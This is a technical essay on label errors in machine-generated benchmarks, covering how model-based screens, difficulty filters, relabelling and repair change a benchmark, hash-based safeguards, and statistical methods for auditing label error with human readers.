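A model can lose a point because its answer is wrong or because the label is wrong, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. In the earlier example of 10,000 parcel messages, 8 percent of the labels are wrong and there are two possible answers. A model that finds the true answer 90 percent of the time, whether or not the label is right, loses points on 920 correctly labelled items that it gets wrong and 720 mislabelled items that it gets right. Wrong labels therefore account for 44 percent of its lost points. If the messages were harder and the model were right only 60 percent of the time, it would lose points on 3,680 correctly labelled items and 480 mislabelled ones, and wrong labels would account for only 12 percent.

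Disagreement with the label is therefore strong evidence of an error in an easy benchmark but weak evidence in a hard one. Tang and Qu's French data are closer to the hard case. Their accuracy figures imply that the models chose the intended sentence in about 47 percent of unsupported pairs and 84 percent of supported ones, so bad labels do make items look hard. But supported pairs are so much more common that they account for about four in five of the models' failures.

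Asking more models doesn't settle whether an item is defective, because models share errors. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan et al., 2026) examined 23,250 items from 18 existing benchmarks that combine images and text. Twelve models all failed on 695 of them, and human reviewers confirmed a defect in 27.8 percent of those, such as a wrong answer, an ambiguous question or a scoring rule that rejects correct answers. After removing items that were too easy or did not need the image, the study flagged 5,477 of the remaining 8,831 as suspicious, using signs such as universal failure and disagreement among models. Five judge models and then human experts narrowed these down to 1,569 defective items, so deleting everything suspicious would have removed about 3,900 items with no confirmed defect. These benchmarks are not machine-generated, so the proportions could differ for items that are.

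A rise in scores after filtering is equally hard to interpret. *STaD* (2026) filtered three sets of reasoning problems, and one model's accuracy rose by 2.3, 2.4 and 9.8 points. The paper takes this as a sign that the removed problems were ambiguous or noisy. In the third set, Math-Hard, the filter removed 551 of 1,324 problems. The model had solved 23 percent of the removed problems and 46 percent of the rest. The difference could arise because the removed problems were faulty or because they were sound but harder. A random-removal baseline would confirm that the change is not due to chance, but distinguishing these two explanations requires someone to judge the removed items, as the native speakers did for the minimal pairs.

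Tang and Qu therefore advise builders to send flagged pairs to people instead of deleting them. *ARCH-B* (2026) followed a similar rule after testing four models on its 2,200 machine-generated questions. All four failed on 147 questions. These could have been difficult, ambiguous or invalid, so the builders reviewed them by hand, along with 866 others that only one or two models had answered correctly.

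### Filters that select on difficulty

Some filters keep or reject a problem based on whether models answer it correctly. *GanitLLM* (2026), a project on mathematics in Bengali, built an evaluation set by keeping only problems that GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast all solved. Each model made three attempts, and its majority answer had to match the label. This removes many wrong labels, but it also removes every problem that any of the three models gets wrong. If those models were tested on the remaining problems under the same conditions, they would score close to 100 percent whatever their real ability.

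*How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025) describes a method that partly avoids this problem for CHASE-MATH, a set of school-level word problems. GPT-4o mini starts from an existing problem and adds a step that uses its answer. For example, if the answer is that Jack has 4 pens, the new step might say that Jill has three times as many. Two other models solve only the new step, and the pipeline discards it if either model's answer differs from GPT-4o mini's. The process then repeats, so the verifiers solve one easy step at a time, while the tested model has to solve the whole chain. The best model scored 65.4 percent on the finished problems, compared with over 90 percent on an older set of similar level.

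The researchers read 100 of these problems and found seven errors. They also tried a simpler method that asks a model to make existing problems more complex. That method produced 34 errors in 100 problems, and the models scored between 83 and 89 percent on them. The method that checks the steps separately therefore had fewer errors and harder problems.

They also removed about three-quarters of the finished problems that GPT-4o mini could solve, to make the set harder, which shrank the pool from about 1,500 problems to 500. A problem with a wrong answer key usually counts as unsolved, so this step mostly removes correct problems and raises the share of incorrect ones. If nearly all the discarded problems were correct, a final error rate of 7 percent corresponds to little more than 2 percent before this step.

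Patel and colleagues suggest checking finished problems with a panel of verifiers that the benchmark will not be used to test. They would keep a problem if at least two verifiers match the stored answer and the others do not agree on a different one, and remove it if a majority agree on a different answer. If the answers are scattered and none matches, a person checks the problem and corrects it if necessary, so this step is not reject-only. The rule avoids the circularity in *GanitLLM* and does not require every verifier to succeed. Patel and colleagues say that it works well but report no measurements. Keeping the verifiers out of the test doesn't make their errors independent of the tested models' errors. None of Tang and Qu's three screening models was among the ten they tested, and the flagged pairs were still much harder.

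*DRBENCHER* discards questions that a model can solve, either from memory or with a browser and other tools. The paper ran this filter on the same candidates with two different models. Filtering with gpt-oss-120b left 113 questions, while filtering with the weaker Llama 4 Maverick left 193. Only 89 questions were in both sets, so gpt-oss-120b removed more than half of the questions that Llama 4 Maverick kept. The choice of filter model therefore determines which questions the benchmark contains and how hard they are, even though it changes no labels.

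Screening may also raise the share of faulty questions, since a filter that keeps unsolved questions is more likely to keep those whose stored answer is wrong. People judged 86 of *DRBENCHER*'s 354 questions invalid, often because the underlying data were out of date or the description fitted more than one thing. Nobody checked the candidate questions before filtering, so the filter's effect on that share is unknown.

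### Items that are easy from the start

A benchmark can be too easy even if its screen is harmless. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests, CondaQA (negation) and DROP (reasoning about quantities). Researchers in the field often rated the machine-written questions and edits as valid, and in several categories preferred them to the human-written ones for following the guidelines more closely.

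The machine-written questions were also easier. Gill and colleagues compared scores using only machine-written items that one of them had judged valid and whose answers at least two of three annotators agreed on. GPT-4o scored 84 percent on the new CondaQA questions and 70 percent on the originals. On DROP, it scored 85 on the new questions and 62 on the originals, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. On these measures, all five models did better on the new questions. The main exception was on a stricter CondaQA measure that requires correct answers for all four versions of a passage, where Llama-3.3-70B scored 36 percent on the new items and 51 percent on the originals. The models' ranking on CondaQA also changed.

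Gill and colleagues applied the agreement check only to the machine-written items, so noise in the human-written tests could explain part of the difference. Any ambiguous questions in those tests would have made them look harder.

This result compares items by two kinds of writer rather than one writer's items before and after a screen. Language models did filter many of the new items. For these, GPT-4 Turbo wrote eight questions per passage, and the pipeline took the first that passed a series of checks. Gill and colleagues leave open whether the structured prompts and checks that made the items valid also made them easier. They report no model scores for the questions that failed the checks, so readers cannot separate the effect of the filters from that of the writer.

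## Unnoticed label changes, relabelling and repair

Screening can change a benchmark's difficulty even if it doesn't alter any of the surviving items. A pipeline meant only to reject items sometimes also changes the labels and texts of the items it keeps, usually because of the format of the screen's reply or the code that handles it. Some builders change labels on purpose, which works better than deletion for some faults.

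### How a reject-only screen ends up changing items

If the builder of the parcel benchmark asks the screen to return each record with a verdict added, and saves whatever comes back, the screen's output becomes the released text. The screen could miscopy "Saturday the 14th" as "Saturday the 4th", or replace the label "late" because its own answer is different.

Models sometimes alter text that they should return intact. *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them* (2026) had models return a text with tags around the parts of its argument. The average alteration rate was 0.23 percent for GPT-2, 0.89 percent for OPT and 7.2 percent for Llama-3, though most of Llama-3's cases were broken output, such as malformed tags, rather than changed words. The format of the reply may matter as much as the model. In a very small test in *The Brain That Goes Quiet* (2026), the same content came back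 exactly in nine of nine trials when placed between marker lines, but in none of nine when placed inside quotation marks or JSON, a common format for structured data. Repetitive text can also be hard to copy. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) cites tests in which frontier models copied random strings almost flawlessly but failed on long runs of one character. Given 300 identical characters to copy, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 in one case and 224 in another.

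Verdicts can also end up on the wrong rows. For example, the builder might send 20 messages in one call and get only 19 verdicts back because the model skipped the seventh message. If the code matches verdicts to messages by position, message 7 gets the verdict meant for message 8, and so on to the end of the batch. The labels don't change, but the screen now rejects those messages almost at random. If this happened to every verdict of the first screen in the arithmetic section, the screen would reject about 13 percent of both the correctly and the incorrectly labelled items, and the label error would stay at 8 percent. The labels themselves can shift in a similar way if the code deletes a row from a file of texts but not from the matching file of labels. Every later message then gets its neighbour's label, and with two equally common labels in random order, about half of these shifted labels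 would be wrong.

I found no count of how often this happens in screening pipelines, but *SynthAVE* reports a related fault in its generator, which attached some product attributes to the wrong product's identifier. The project's code also records "unknown" when it cannot read a judge's reply, even though "unknown" is one of the three real labels. That does little harm when 21 judges vote. With a single judge, defaulting to "keep" would let items through without a readable verdict, and defaulting to "reject" would remove items that tend to produce garbled replies.

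A repair step can rewrite the text so that the old label no longer fits. In the parcel message, for example, the courier left a card on Thursday evening and the customer collected the parcel on Saturday. A model asked to remove the ambiguity might write that the courier delivered the parcel on Thursday, which would make the message clear but its label, "late", wrong.

*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), from NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, describes the same problem in translation, where a model rewrites the question but the answer key stays the same. In science questions, a weakened "except" can change which option is right, and the gene symbols "Rr" and "rr" can become identical in a script without capitals. In programming tasks, models sometimes repaired the source without flagging the change. If a description mentioned a dictionary but the reference code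 expected a list, a model might rewrite the description to match the code, which may improve the item but means it is no longer a translation of the original.

Finally, the screen may change partway through. The provider may update the model behind a name, or the builder may tighten the prompt after reading the first few thousand verdicts. If only the "late" messages go through the stricter prompt, the class balance shifts in a way that looks like a property of those messages. Changing the model could have a larger effect than changing the prompt. In *SynthAVE*, the accuracy of single judges ranged from 76 to 92 percent and varied more between model families than between prompts.

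Labels can keep changing after release. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can compute medical scores from patient notes. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark's builders began posting replacement versions in November 2025 with only brief notes on what had changed. Ye and colleagues came much closer to reproducing Anthropic's reported scores with the original labels than with one of the later versions. Two published MedCalc-Bench scores may therefore be based on different labels.

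### What long editing runs do to documents

Models do much more damage when they edit documents repeatedly. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of documents from 52 professional domains, such as accounting and music notation. Each editing task comes with its inverse. A model might split a ledger into one file per expense category, then merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would end with the original document, so any difference measures the damage. After ten round trips (20 edits), the documents had degraded by an average of 25 percent for the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) and an average of 50 percent across all 19.

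A single screening call is a much milder case. After one round trip, the three best models had lost only 3 to 6 percent of the content. Losses were smaller for short documents. With documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), GPT 5.4 lost 3 percent after one round trip and 9 percent after ten. A parcel message is far shorter than that, and screening doesn't require restructuring it. The models tested date from early 2026 or before. GPT-4o kept 15 percent of the content where GPT 5.4 kept 72 percent, so newer models probably keep even more.

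Still, asking an agent to "remove the rejected items from this file" is riskier than having ordinary code do it. About 80 percent of the loss came from occasional failures that each lowered the score by at least 10 points in one round trip, so a spot check of a few records could easily miss them. The best models mostly corrupted content and rarely deleted it, so the number of records would often look right. The four models that Laban and colleagues tested with tools for editing files and running code did about 6 points worse on average with them, although the set-up was basic.

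### Safeguards, step by step

The following routine prevents most of these changes and exposes the rest.

1. Before screening, give every item an identifier and store a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and changing a single character gives a different one. Put the identifier, text and label into the same hash. A list of separate label hashes would look the same after two items had swapped labels.
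2. Have the screen return only the identifier and a verdict, with a short reason if that is useful. The code should never copy item text or labels from the reply.
3. Check that every identifier comes back exactly once with a permitted verdict. If one is missing, repeated or unreadable, record "no verdict" and ask again.
4. Let code delete the rejected items from the original file.
5. Compute the hashes again and compare them with the stored ones. Stop the release if any surviving item differs.
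6. Log how many items of each class the generator produced, the screen rejected and the release contains. The last two numbers must add up to the first. This also reveals any shift in class balance.
7. Keep the rejected items and the reasons. Without them, nobody could have found out that the screen for *AgentDrift* rejected mostly correct labels.
8. Store the exact model version, prompt version and time with each verdict, as *SynthAVE* does. If the model or prompt changes, screen the whole pool again with the new one.

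This process needs no extra model calls unless something goes wrong. It doesn't catch labels that were wrong from the start, because a label that hasn't changed still matches its hash, even if it is wrong.

### What happens when judges relabel

*SynthAVE* allows a comparison of relabelling and rejection on the same items. Each of its 12,726 items pairs a product description with a claimed attribute, such as "color: silver". The label records whether the description supports the claim ("correct"), contradicts it ("incorrect") or does neither ("unknown"). The generator wrote each description to fit a chosen label, and 21 judges then voted on the label. The builders accepted an item if the vote matched the chosen label, and an expert decided the other 1,416 cases.

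The expert found that 946 of the 1,416 disputed labels were wrong. The vote had the right answer for 786 of them, which the paper presents as correcting 83 percent of the errors. But measured against the expert, the vote was wrong on 630 items. It failed to fix 160 of the original errors (946 minus 786) and replaced 470 correct labels with wrong ones. This matches the number of disputed labels that were originally correct (1,416 minus 946). The project's figures for how often the vote replaced a correct label with a wrong one, between 3.0 and 4.6 percent depending on the language, give the same total. The paper also states that 98 percent of the labels flagged by the judges were wrong, but these counts give 67 percent.

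The 470 errors would be in the released data if the expert's decision had not replaced the vote. A full comparison also has to include errors that the judges missed. An annotator read 400 of the undisputed items and disagreed with 12 of the labels. From this, the builders estimate that 2.4 percent of all undisputed labels are wrong. The table applies that rate to four ways of handling the disputed items.

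| Disputed items | Items released | Wrong labels (estimated) | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original labels | 12,726 | 1,210 | 9.5% |
| Replace labels with the vote | 12,726 | 900 | 7.1% |
| Reject the items | 11,310 | 270 | 2.4% |
| Let an expert decide | 12,726 | 270 | 2.1% |

The same judges reduce label error far more by rejecting than by relabelling. When a judge and a label disagree, at least one is wrong, and rejecting the item doesn't require knowing which. Rejection also discards 470 good items, and the loss is uneven across the two labels. The published accuracies imply that rejection would remove 21 to 32 percent of the items labelled "incorrect" but only 3 to 4 percent of those labelled "correct". An expert avoids that loss by reading 11 percent of the items. The last row assumes that the expert was always right, although only one person decided these cases.

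Comparing class counts alone would have missed most of the corrections. The expert changed 946 labels, but the "incorrect" class shrank by only 232 items, and the other two classes together grew by the same number. The other 714 changes cancelled out in the counts, so the routine above compares hashes as well.

### When deletion would cost too much

When a large share of the labels is wrong, rejecting the mislabelled items discards much of the dataset. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) checked two collections that label English text with formulas in first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every student attends". GPT-4 generated MALLS, whose creators had described the test items as human-checked. Two reviewers with training in logic found wrong formulas in 117 of 275 FOLIO entries (42.5 percent) and 42 of 100 MALLS entries. One MALLS sentence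 says that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. Its formula reverses the condition by stating that if a vacation is relaxing, it includes them.

The FOLIO figure depends on what counts as one entry. Some entries are whole stories of about six sentences, and a single bad sentence makes the entry wrong. If each wrong entry has one bad sentence, about 18 percent of sentences would be wrong. Deleting the wrong entries would still remove more than two-fifths of both sets.

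Correcting the FOLIO formulas raised the scores of three models by 11 to 23 points. The models scored between 47.5 and 50.9 percent on the original formulas. On the corrected ones, Gemma 4 31B scored 74.2 percent and the next best model scored 61.5, so the wrong labels had hidden most of Gemma's lead. Some of the gain may have come from the corrected list of symbols to use, which the models also received.

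Brunello and colleagues then tried to reduce the human work. A model labels each formula "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and writes a new formula unless the label is "yes". People check the uncertain cases first, then the "no" cases. In a simulation with a reader who never errs, FOLIO reached 90 percent correct after the reader had checked 20 percent of the entries, and MALLS reached it after 5 percent. If the reader checked the original entries in random order, they would have to check 76 percent of them.

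Most of that saving on MALLS comes from the model's relabelling. Only 58 percent of the set's formulas are correct at the start, so fixing 5 percent of the entries by hand could raise that to 63 percent at most. Relabelling helps here because so many labels were wrong. When Brunello and colleagues applied the method to 213 formulas that were already correct, it damaged up to 5 percent of them. A benchmark that starts with 2 percent wrong labels could therefore end up worse.

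The alternative is to use the model as a reject-only screen. More than 97 percent of the formulas it answered "yes" to were correct, but these made up only about half of each set. Brunello and colleagues warn that keeping only them may discard the hardest entries.

Replacing the label of an ambiguous item does not resolve the ambiguity. The reviewers found 51 percent of the MALLS sentences ambiguous. For example, "either monkeys or birds" may or may not allow both. They chose one reading by a fixed convention and marked the affected entries so users can exclude them or choose another reading. The released records contain the old formula, the new one and an explanation of each correction.

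### When the rule itself is wrong

To label MedCalc-Bench, GPT-4 extracted facts from each patient note, and one of 55 scripts then computed the score from them. Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute the scores for the 1,047 test items without seeing the original labels. They accepted an answer when at least four of five runs agreed, or when three agreed and a fourth was close. This gave 887 new labels, of which 220 differed from the original by more than 5 percent and another 66 indicated that the score could not be computed from the note. At least 27 percent of the 1,047 original labels were therefore probably wrong.

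Three physicians then computed 50 of the disputed scores. Only one physician judged each item, mostly without seeing either label. They agreed with the new label in 37 cases and with the original in 10. The researchers had picked items with large disagreements, so the original labels are correct much more often overall than the 20 percent found here. The new labels were wrong, or at least debatable, in about a quarter of these cases, which is too often to overwrite labels without a physician's review.

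Deleting items would be a poor remedy for several of the faults. One script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted a value twice. Rejecting the items that a screen flags would leave the script in place, along with any wrong scores that the screen missed. Correcting and rerunning the script fixes all the wrong scores it produced, including those in the training set. Ye and colleagues applied the same principle to their own labels. When a physician's answer exposed a systematic mistake in how the model computed a score, they also revised the labels that no physician had read.

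Other items ask for a score that the note cannot support, such as a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar is low. Ye and colleagues advise relabelling these as "N/A" instead of discarding them, because a medical model should be able to recognise when it cannot answer. Others have no single right answer until someone rewrites the question. Some notes cover weeks of treatment, but the question doesn't say which day to score. One opioid conversion depends on which edition of the US guidelines applies, so the meaning of its label can change even if the data stays the same.

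On the 887 relabelled items, four frontier models scored 62.5 to 69.4 percent with the original labels and 16 to 23 percentage points higher with the new ones. Part of that increase could come from errors the models share with Gemini, since physicians had checked only a few of the new labels.

The Indic suite found a similar fault in IndicIFEval, which uses code to check whether a model followed instructions in Indian languages. The code silently failed to enforce a constraint in 2,171 rows. In another 379, a check on letter frequency replaced letters outside the basic Latin alphabet with random Latin ones, so it tested something the prompt hadn't asked for. The Indic suite corrected the code and kept all of these rows. Screening the prompts alone would have given no reason to reject them.

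### Repair followed by another judgement

A builder could also let a model repair flawed items and then judge them again. The Indic suite used this method to translate English benchmarks. One prompt translated each item, a second scored the translation and listed its errors, and a third corrected the listed passages. The judge then rescored the item, with a pass mark of 98. At first, 89.8 percent of items passed. Of those sent for correction, 48.5 percent passed the second time. The number of items with major or critical errors fell from 1,721 to 170.

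The same kind of judge whose feedback had guided the corrections also measured that drop, so it may overstate the improvement. Native speakers reviewed all the items that still failed and a random 20 percent of those that passed. They found that 26.9 percent of the passing items they reviewed were invalid and about 45 percent of the failing ones were acceptable as they stood. Results differed widely by language, with 96 percent of the reviewed items valid in Nepali but only 47 percent in Tamil.

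If the sample represents all passing items, the judge was barely useful as a final screen. About 95 percent of the items passed, so roughly 28 percent of the whole pool was flawed after correction, and rejecting every failing item would have lowered that only to 27 percent. The judge caught about a tenth of the flawed items. The release includes the human reviewers' corrections, but they read only 20 percent of the passing items, so about a fifth of the suite would still be invalid. However, a caption in the paper says that the sample came only from corrected items. If so, the 26.9 percent flaw rate applies to only about one item in twenty, and nobody has measured the rest.

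### Rejecting, asking a person or rewriting the rule

Before deleting anything, a builder should sort the rejected items by template, script and class. If the rejections cluster, the likely cause is a faulty rule, which deleting or correcting individual items will not fix. The builder should correct the rule, recompute the labels of all the items it produced, including those the screen accepted, and screen the pool again under a new version number. If the generator's instructions are at fault, as in the first draft for *AgentDrift*, the items need replacing. Rejections can also cluster because the screen misjudges a whole category, as happened with that project's hard negatives, so someone should read a few of the items before changing the rule.

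Rejection suits scattered flaws in items that are easy to replace. It is also the only option when missing information cannot be recovered. The Indic suite's cleanup of MILU, a collection of Indian exam questions, removed all 480 questions that referred to a missing figure or passage, but repaired 482 of the 1,007 with translation defects.

A person should decide the labels of disputed items when those items are hard to replace, belong mostly to one class, or are the difficult cases the benchmark is meant to test. *SynthAVE* needed human decisions for 11 percent of its items, which is affordable for product descriptions but much less so for patient notes. If the builder cannot pay for that much human review, it is safer to reject the disputed items and publish how many each class lost than to let a model overwrite their labels.

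## Measuring label error with a human audit

To choose between rejecting items, relabeling them and rewriting the rule, a builder needs to know how many labels are wrong and whether the wrong ones are among the accepted or the rejected items. The screen's verdicts can't establish this, so people have to read a sample. In the parcel example, 600 readings are enough to show that the screen works, provided half are of rejected items.

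### The order of work

In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) audited a small language model that labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and published a protocol for reading postings in both groups. An audit of a reject-only screen can follow much the same order.

1. Freeze the pool and the verdicts, rejected items included. If the builder later changes the screen, the audit needs a fresh sample.
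2. Write down the labelling rule, including the awkward cases. For parcels, it has to state whether a failed delivery attempt counts as delivery.
3. Draw items at random from the accepted and from the rejected ones, separately within each class. Nobody may swap in a more interesting item.
4. Shuffle the sample and hide the verdict, the screen's reason and the label.
5. Have at least two people read each item independently and answer two questions. Is the text coherent? Which label does the rule give? "More than one" and "cannot tell" are permitted answers, and readers quote the words that decided the matter.
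6. Compare the readers' answers with each other, settle disagreements by the written rule, and send what remains to a third person. Keep the original answers and publish how often the readers agreed. Only then compare the settled answers with the stored labels.
7. Weight the results back to the pool. If readers judge 300 of 8,680 accepted items, each reading stands for about 29 items. If they judge 300 of 1,320 rejected ones, each stands for 4.4.

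Asking the two questions separately lets auditors count wrong labels apart from clumsy or contradictory texts. Few of the human checks described earlier did this.

Farahat's study of pay offers some evidence for hiding information from readers. One person read 200 job postings with the salary visible, then again without it. The relationship between pay and whether the person called a posting remote was about three times as steep when the salary was visible. The difference is uncertain with so few postings, but seeing a screen's verdict could sway a reader in the same way. Hiding too much also causes errors. Farahat's first reading sheets left out every sentence that mentioned pay, and in 6 to 12 percent of postings this removed the words about remote work.

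### What the rejected items add

Let w(R) be the share of the pool that the screen rejects, and let e(R) and e(A) be the shares of wrong labels among rejected and accepted items. The error rate of the whole pool is a weighted average of the two:

e = w(R) e(R) + [1 − w(R)] e(A)

After screening, only the accepted items remain, so the residual error is e(A). Subtracting it from both sides gives the fall in label error:

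e − e(A) = w(R) × [e(R) − e(A)]

For the first screen in the arithmetic section, e(R) is 400 out of 1,320 parcel messages (30.3 percent) and e(A) is 400 out of 8,680 (4.6 percent). The screen therefore lowers the error rate by 0.132 × (30.3 − 4.6), or 3.4 percentage points.

Auditing only the accepted items gives the residual error but leaves e(R) unknown. For the parcels, e(R) could then be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and the screen could have raised the error rate by as much as 0.6 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 12.6.

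The identity also limits how much a lenient screen can reduce label error. The difference in brackets can't exceed 100 points, so the share of wrong answer keys can't fall by more than the share of items rejected. The screen for *MS-Exam-Gen* rejected 0.8 percent of its first batch, so it lowered the share of wrong keys by at most 0.8 points.

### How precise 600 readings are

The builder knows w(R) exactly, since it is a count of verdicts. The uncertainty comes from the two samples, of sizes n(R) and n(A):

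variance of the fall = w(R)² × [ e(R)(1 − e(R)) / n(R) + e(A)(1 − e(A)) / n(A) ]

With 300 readings in each group, the variance is 0.132² × (0.211/300 + 0.044/300), or about 0.0000148. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.385 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent margin of 1.96 × 0.385, or 0.75 points. The fall is 3.4 points, plus or minus 0.75, so we can rule out that the screen had no effect.

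The residual error is 4.6 percent, give or take 2.4 percentage points, based on a variance of e(A)(1 − e(A))/n(A). The same readings measure the effect of screening more precisely, because the effect comes only from removing 13 percent of the pool and its formula multiplies the sampling error by 0.13.

These margins are slightly too wide because they ignore that the pool is finite. Multiplying each term in the brackets by (1 − n/N), where N is the size of the group, reduces the first margin to 0.68. The margin for the residual error hardly changes because the readers cover only 3 percent of the accepted items, compared with almost a quarter of the rejected ones. The symmetric margin is also rough when errors are few. If readers find 14 wrong labels among 300 accepted items, Wilson's interval, which is more accurate here, runs from 2.8 to 7.7 percent.

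How to divide the readings depends on the aim. To measure the fall in error most precisely, a builder would read about 410 rejected and 190 accepted parcels. Compared with an even split, this narrows the margin for the fall only from 0.75 to 0.71 points but widens the margin for the residual error from 2.4 to 3.0, so the even split is a sensible compromise. Measuring the residual error to within one point takes about 1,700 readings of accepted items, or 1,400 after allowing for the finite pool.

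The same sample also estimates the two rates from the arithmetic section, f much more precisely than s. The estimate of f, the share of correct labels rejected, would be 10 percent, give or take about one point. The estimate of s, the share of wrong labels caught, would be 50 percent, with a plausible range of 37 to 63 percent. That range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on the roughly 14 wrong labels found among the accepted items in the sample, each of which represents 29 items.

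### Small classes and samples with no errors

Suppose the parcel benchmark has a third label, "never arrived", on 260 of the accepted items. A random sample of 300 accepted items would include about nine of them. Even if all nine were correct, up to 28 percent of that class could be mislabelled. Errors at that rate would barely affect the overall estimate, but they would mislead anyone who reports scores by class.

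The remedy is to sample the class separately, say with 60 readings, and weight it by its true size when combining results. The error rate for all classes together is Σ πⱼθⱼ, where πⱼ is the share of group j in the pool and θⱼ the error rate found in it. Its variance is

Σ πⱼ² (1 − nⱼ/Nⱼ) Sⱼ² / nⱼ

where Sⱼ² is approximately θⱼ(1 − θⱼ). The groups here are combinations of class and verdict.

If the readers find no errors in a sample, this formula gives a variance of zero, which is wrong. The *rule of three* covers this case. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance of finding none in n random readings is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, so if 60 readings turn up no errors, the error rate is below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to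 surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, and gives it for samples larger than 30.

Farahat relied on it for the largest group in the LinkedIn data, 28,500 postings that the model had not flagged and that contained no remote-work keyword. Readers checked 336 of them and found none that were remote, which still allows for up to about 250 remote postings in the group. After the first readings, the upper limit on the remote share had been 3.3 percent, or roughly 940 postings, enough to shift one of the study's main estimates noticeably.

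The rule also helps plan a second round. A common formula, *Neyman allocation*, assigns readings to each group in proportion to its size times the spread of its first-round results. A group with no errors in the first round has a spread of zero and would get no more readings, even though its true error rate may be above zero. Farahat therefore calculates the spread as if the error rate were 3/n.

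### Verification bias

In medicine, the distortion that comes from judging a test mainly on the cases it sends forward is called *verification bias*. For example, doctors refer patients with abnormal cancer screening results for a biopsy, but few patients with normal results have one. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers (91 percent) and correctly clears 35 of 60 patients without cancer (58 percent).

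The Begg–Greenes method takes the cancer rate among biopsied people and applies it to everyone with the same scan result. Two-thirds of the 100 people with abnormal scans is about 67 cancers, and one-eighth of the 400 people with normal scans is 50. The scan therefore finds 57 percent of cancers and clears 91 percent of healthy people.

The equal samples from the parcel pool need the same correction as Cho and Lee's. Readers would find about 91 wrong labels among 300 rejected items and 14 among 300 accepted ones. Without weights, the screen seems to catch 87 percent of wrong labels and reject 42 percent of correct ones, but the true figures are 50 percent and 10 percent.

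Benchmark builders usually have readers check only the items the screen accepts, leaving the rejected ones unchecked, which is the opposite of the omission doctors make. This doesn't bias the estimate of residual error, the error rate among accepted items, because that rate is a kind of predictive value. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, predictive values remain unbiased if the decision to check a case depends only on the test result. The estimate can be biased if readers choose items for another reason, as when *RankJudge*'s readers started with the items most models had missed. The Begg–Greenes correction also assumes that the decision to check a case depends only on the test result.

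The correction can't make up for too few readings. In Cronin and Vickers's example, the scan's estimated catch rate would be 77 percent if two of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, 87 percent if one did, and 100 percent if none did. A single patient out of 500 therefore changes the estimate by ten points or more. For the same reason, s is hard to estimate for a screen that misses few wrong labels.

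Many medical researchers overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which Greenes and Begg found unrecognised verification bias in 26 percent of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. A later review found the bias in 54 percent of 112 studies.

Sampling from the whole pool avoids this problem. Veskoukis and Kalles (2025), in *Governance by Evidence*, used a language model to filter 19,405 records of research papers in several stages. They then drew 1,000 records without regard to the model's verdicts and gave them to one reader, who did not see those verdicts. The first stage was meant to keep papers about decision trees, a type of statistical model. Based on the weighted results, an estimated 60 percent of papers were irrelevant before this stage and 6 percent after it.

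A later stage kept papers whose abstracts named the variables in such a model. It rejected about nine in ten papers, and although only 3 percent of those were good, they made up 27 percent of all the good papers. Farahat's data have a similar pattern. About 95 percent of the postings that the model flagged as remote were remote according to their text, so a check of flagged postings would have passed the model, even though it missed 55 percent of the postings that employers had marked as remote.

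### Stopping early

The margins above assume that the builder decides in advance how many items to read. If the auditor instead reads 50 items, checks the interval, and reads 50 more until the result seems clear, an ordinary 95 percent interval will miss the true error rate more than 5 percent of the time, because each check is another chance to stop on an interval that misses it. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each item read, with at most a 5 percent chance that any of them misses the true rate. The auditor can therefore stop whenever the current interval is narrow enough.

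*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a method for checking the labels of a fixed dataset. ATLAS divides the items into groups, such as by label and source, and predicts each group's error rate from the items read so far. It usually picks the next group with probability proportional to its number of unread items times the predicted spread, but sometimes uses the number of unread items alone to avoid neglecting any group. An expert then reads a random item from the chosen group. The new estimate for the whole dataset is the predicted error rate plus a correction for how far this reading differs from its prediction, scaled up if the item was unlikely to be drawn. Because of this correction, poor predictions widen the interval but do not bias the estimates.

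To turn the estimates into intervals, Lin and colleagues place two imaginary bets against every possible error rate, one that the true rate is higher and one that it is lower. Each bet starts with a capital of 1. The bets against the true rate are fair, so by Ville's inequality each has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching a capital of 40. The method discards every rate for which either bet has reached 40. Because there are two bets, the chance of ever discarding the true rate is at most 5 percent, however often the auditor looks.

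They replayed audits on four datasets with known corrections. The table gives the median number of readings needed to estimate the mislabel rate to within 2 points at 95.5 percent confidence.

| Dataset | ATLAS, choosing groups | ATLAS, random order | Older confidence sequence | Ordinary interval, size fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife records | 603 | 814 | 4,021 | 1,481 |
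| CIFAR-10N (images) | 790 | 980 | 4,035 | 1,434 |
| ReImageNet (images) | 1,394 | 1,539 | 2,216 | 748 |
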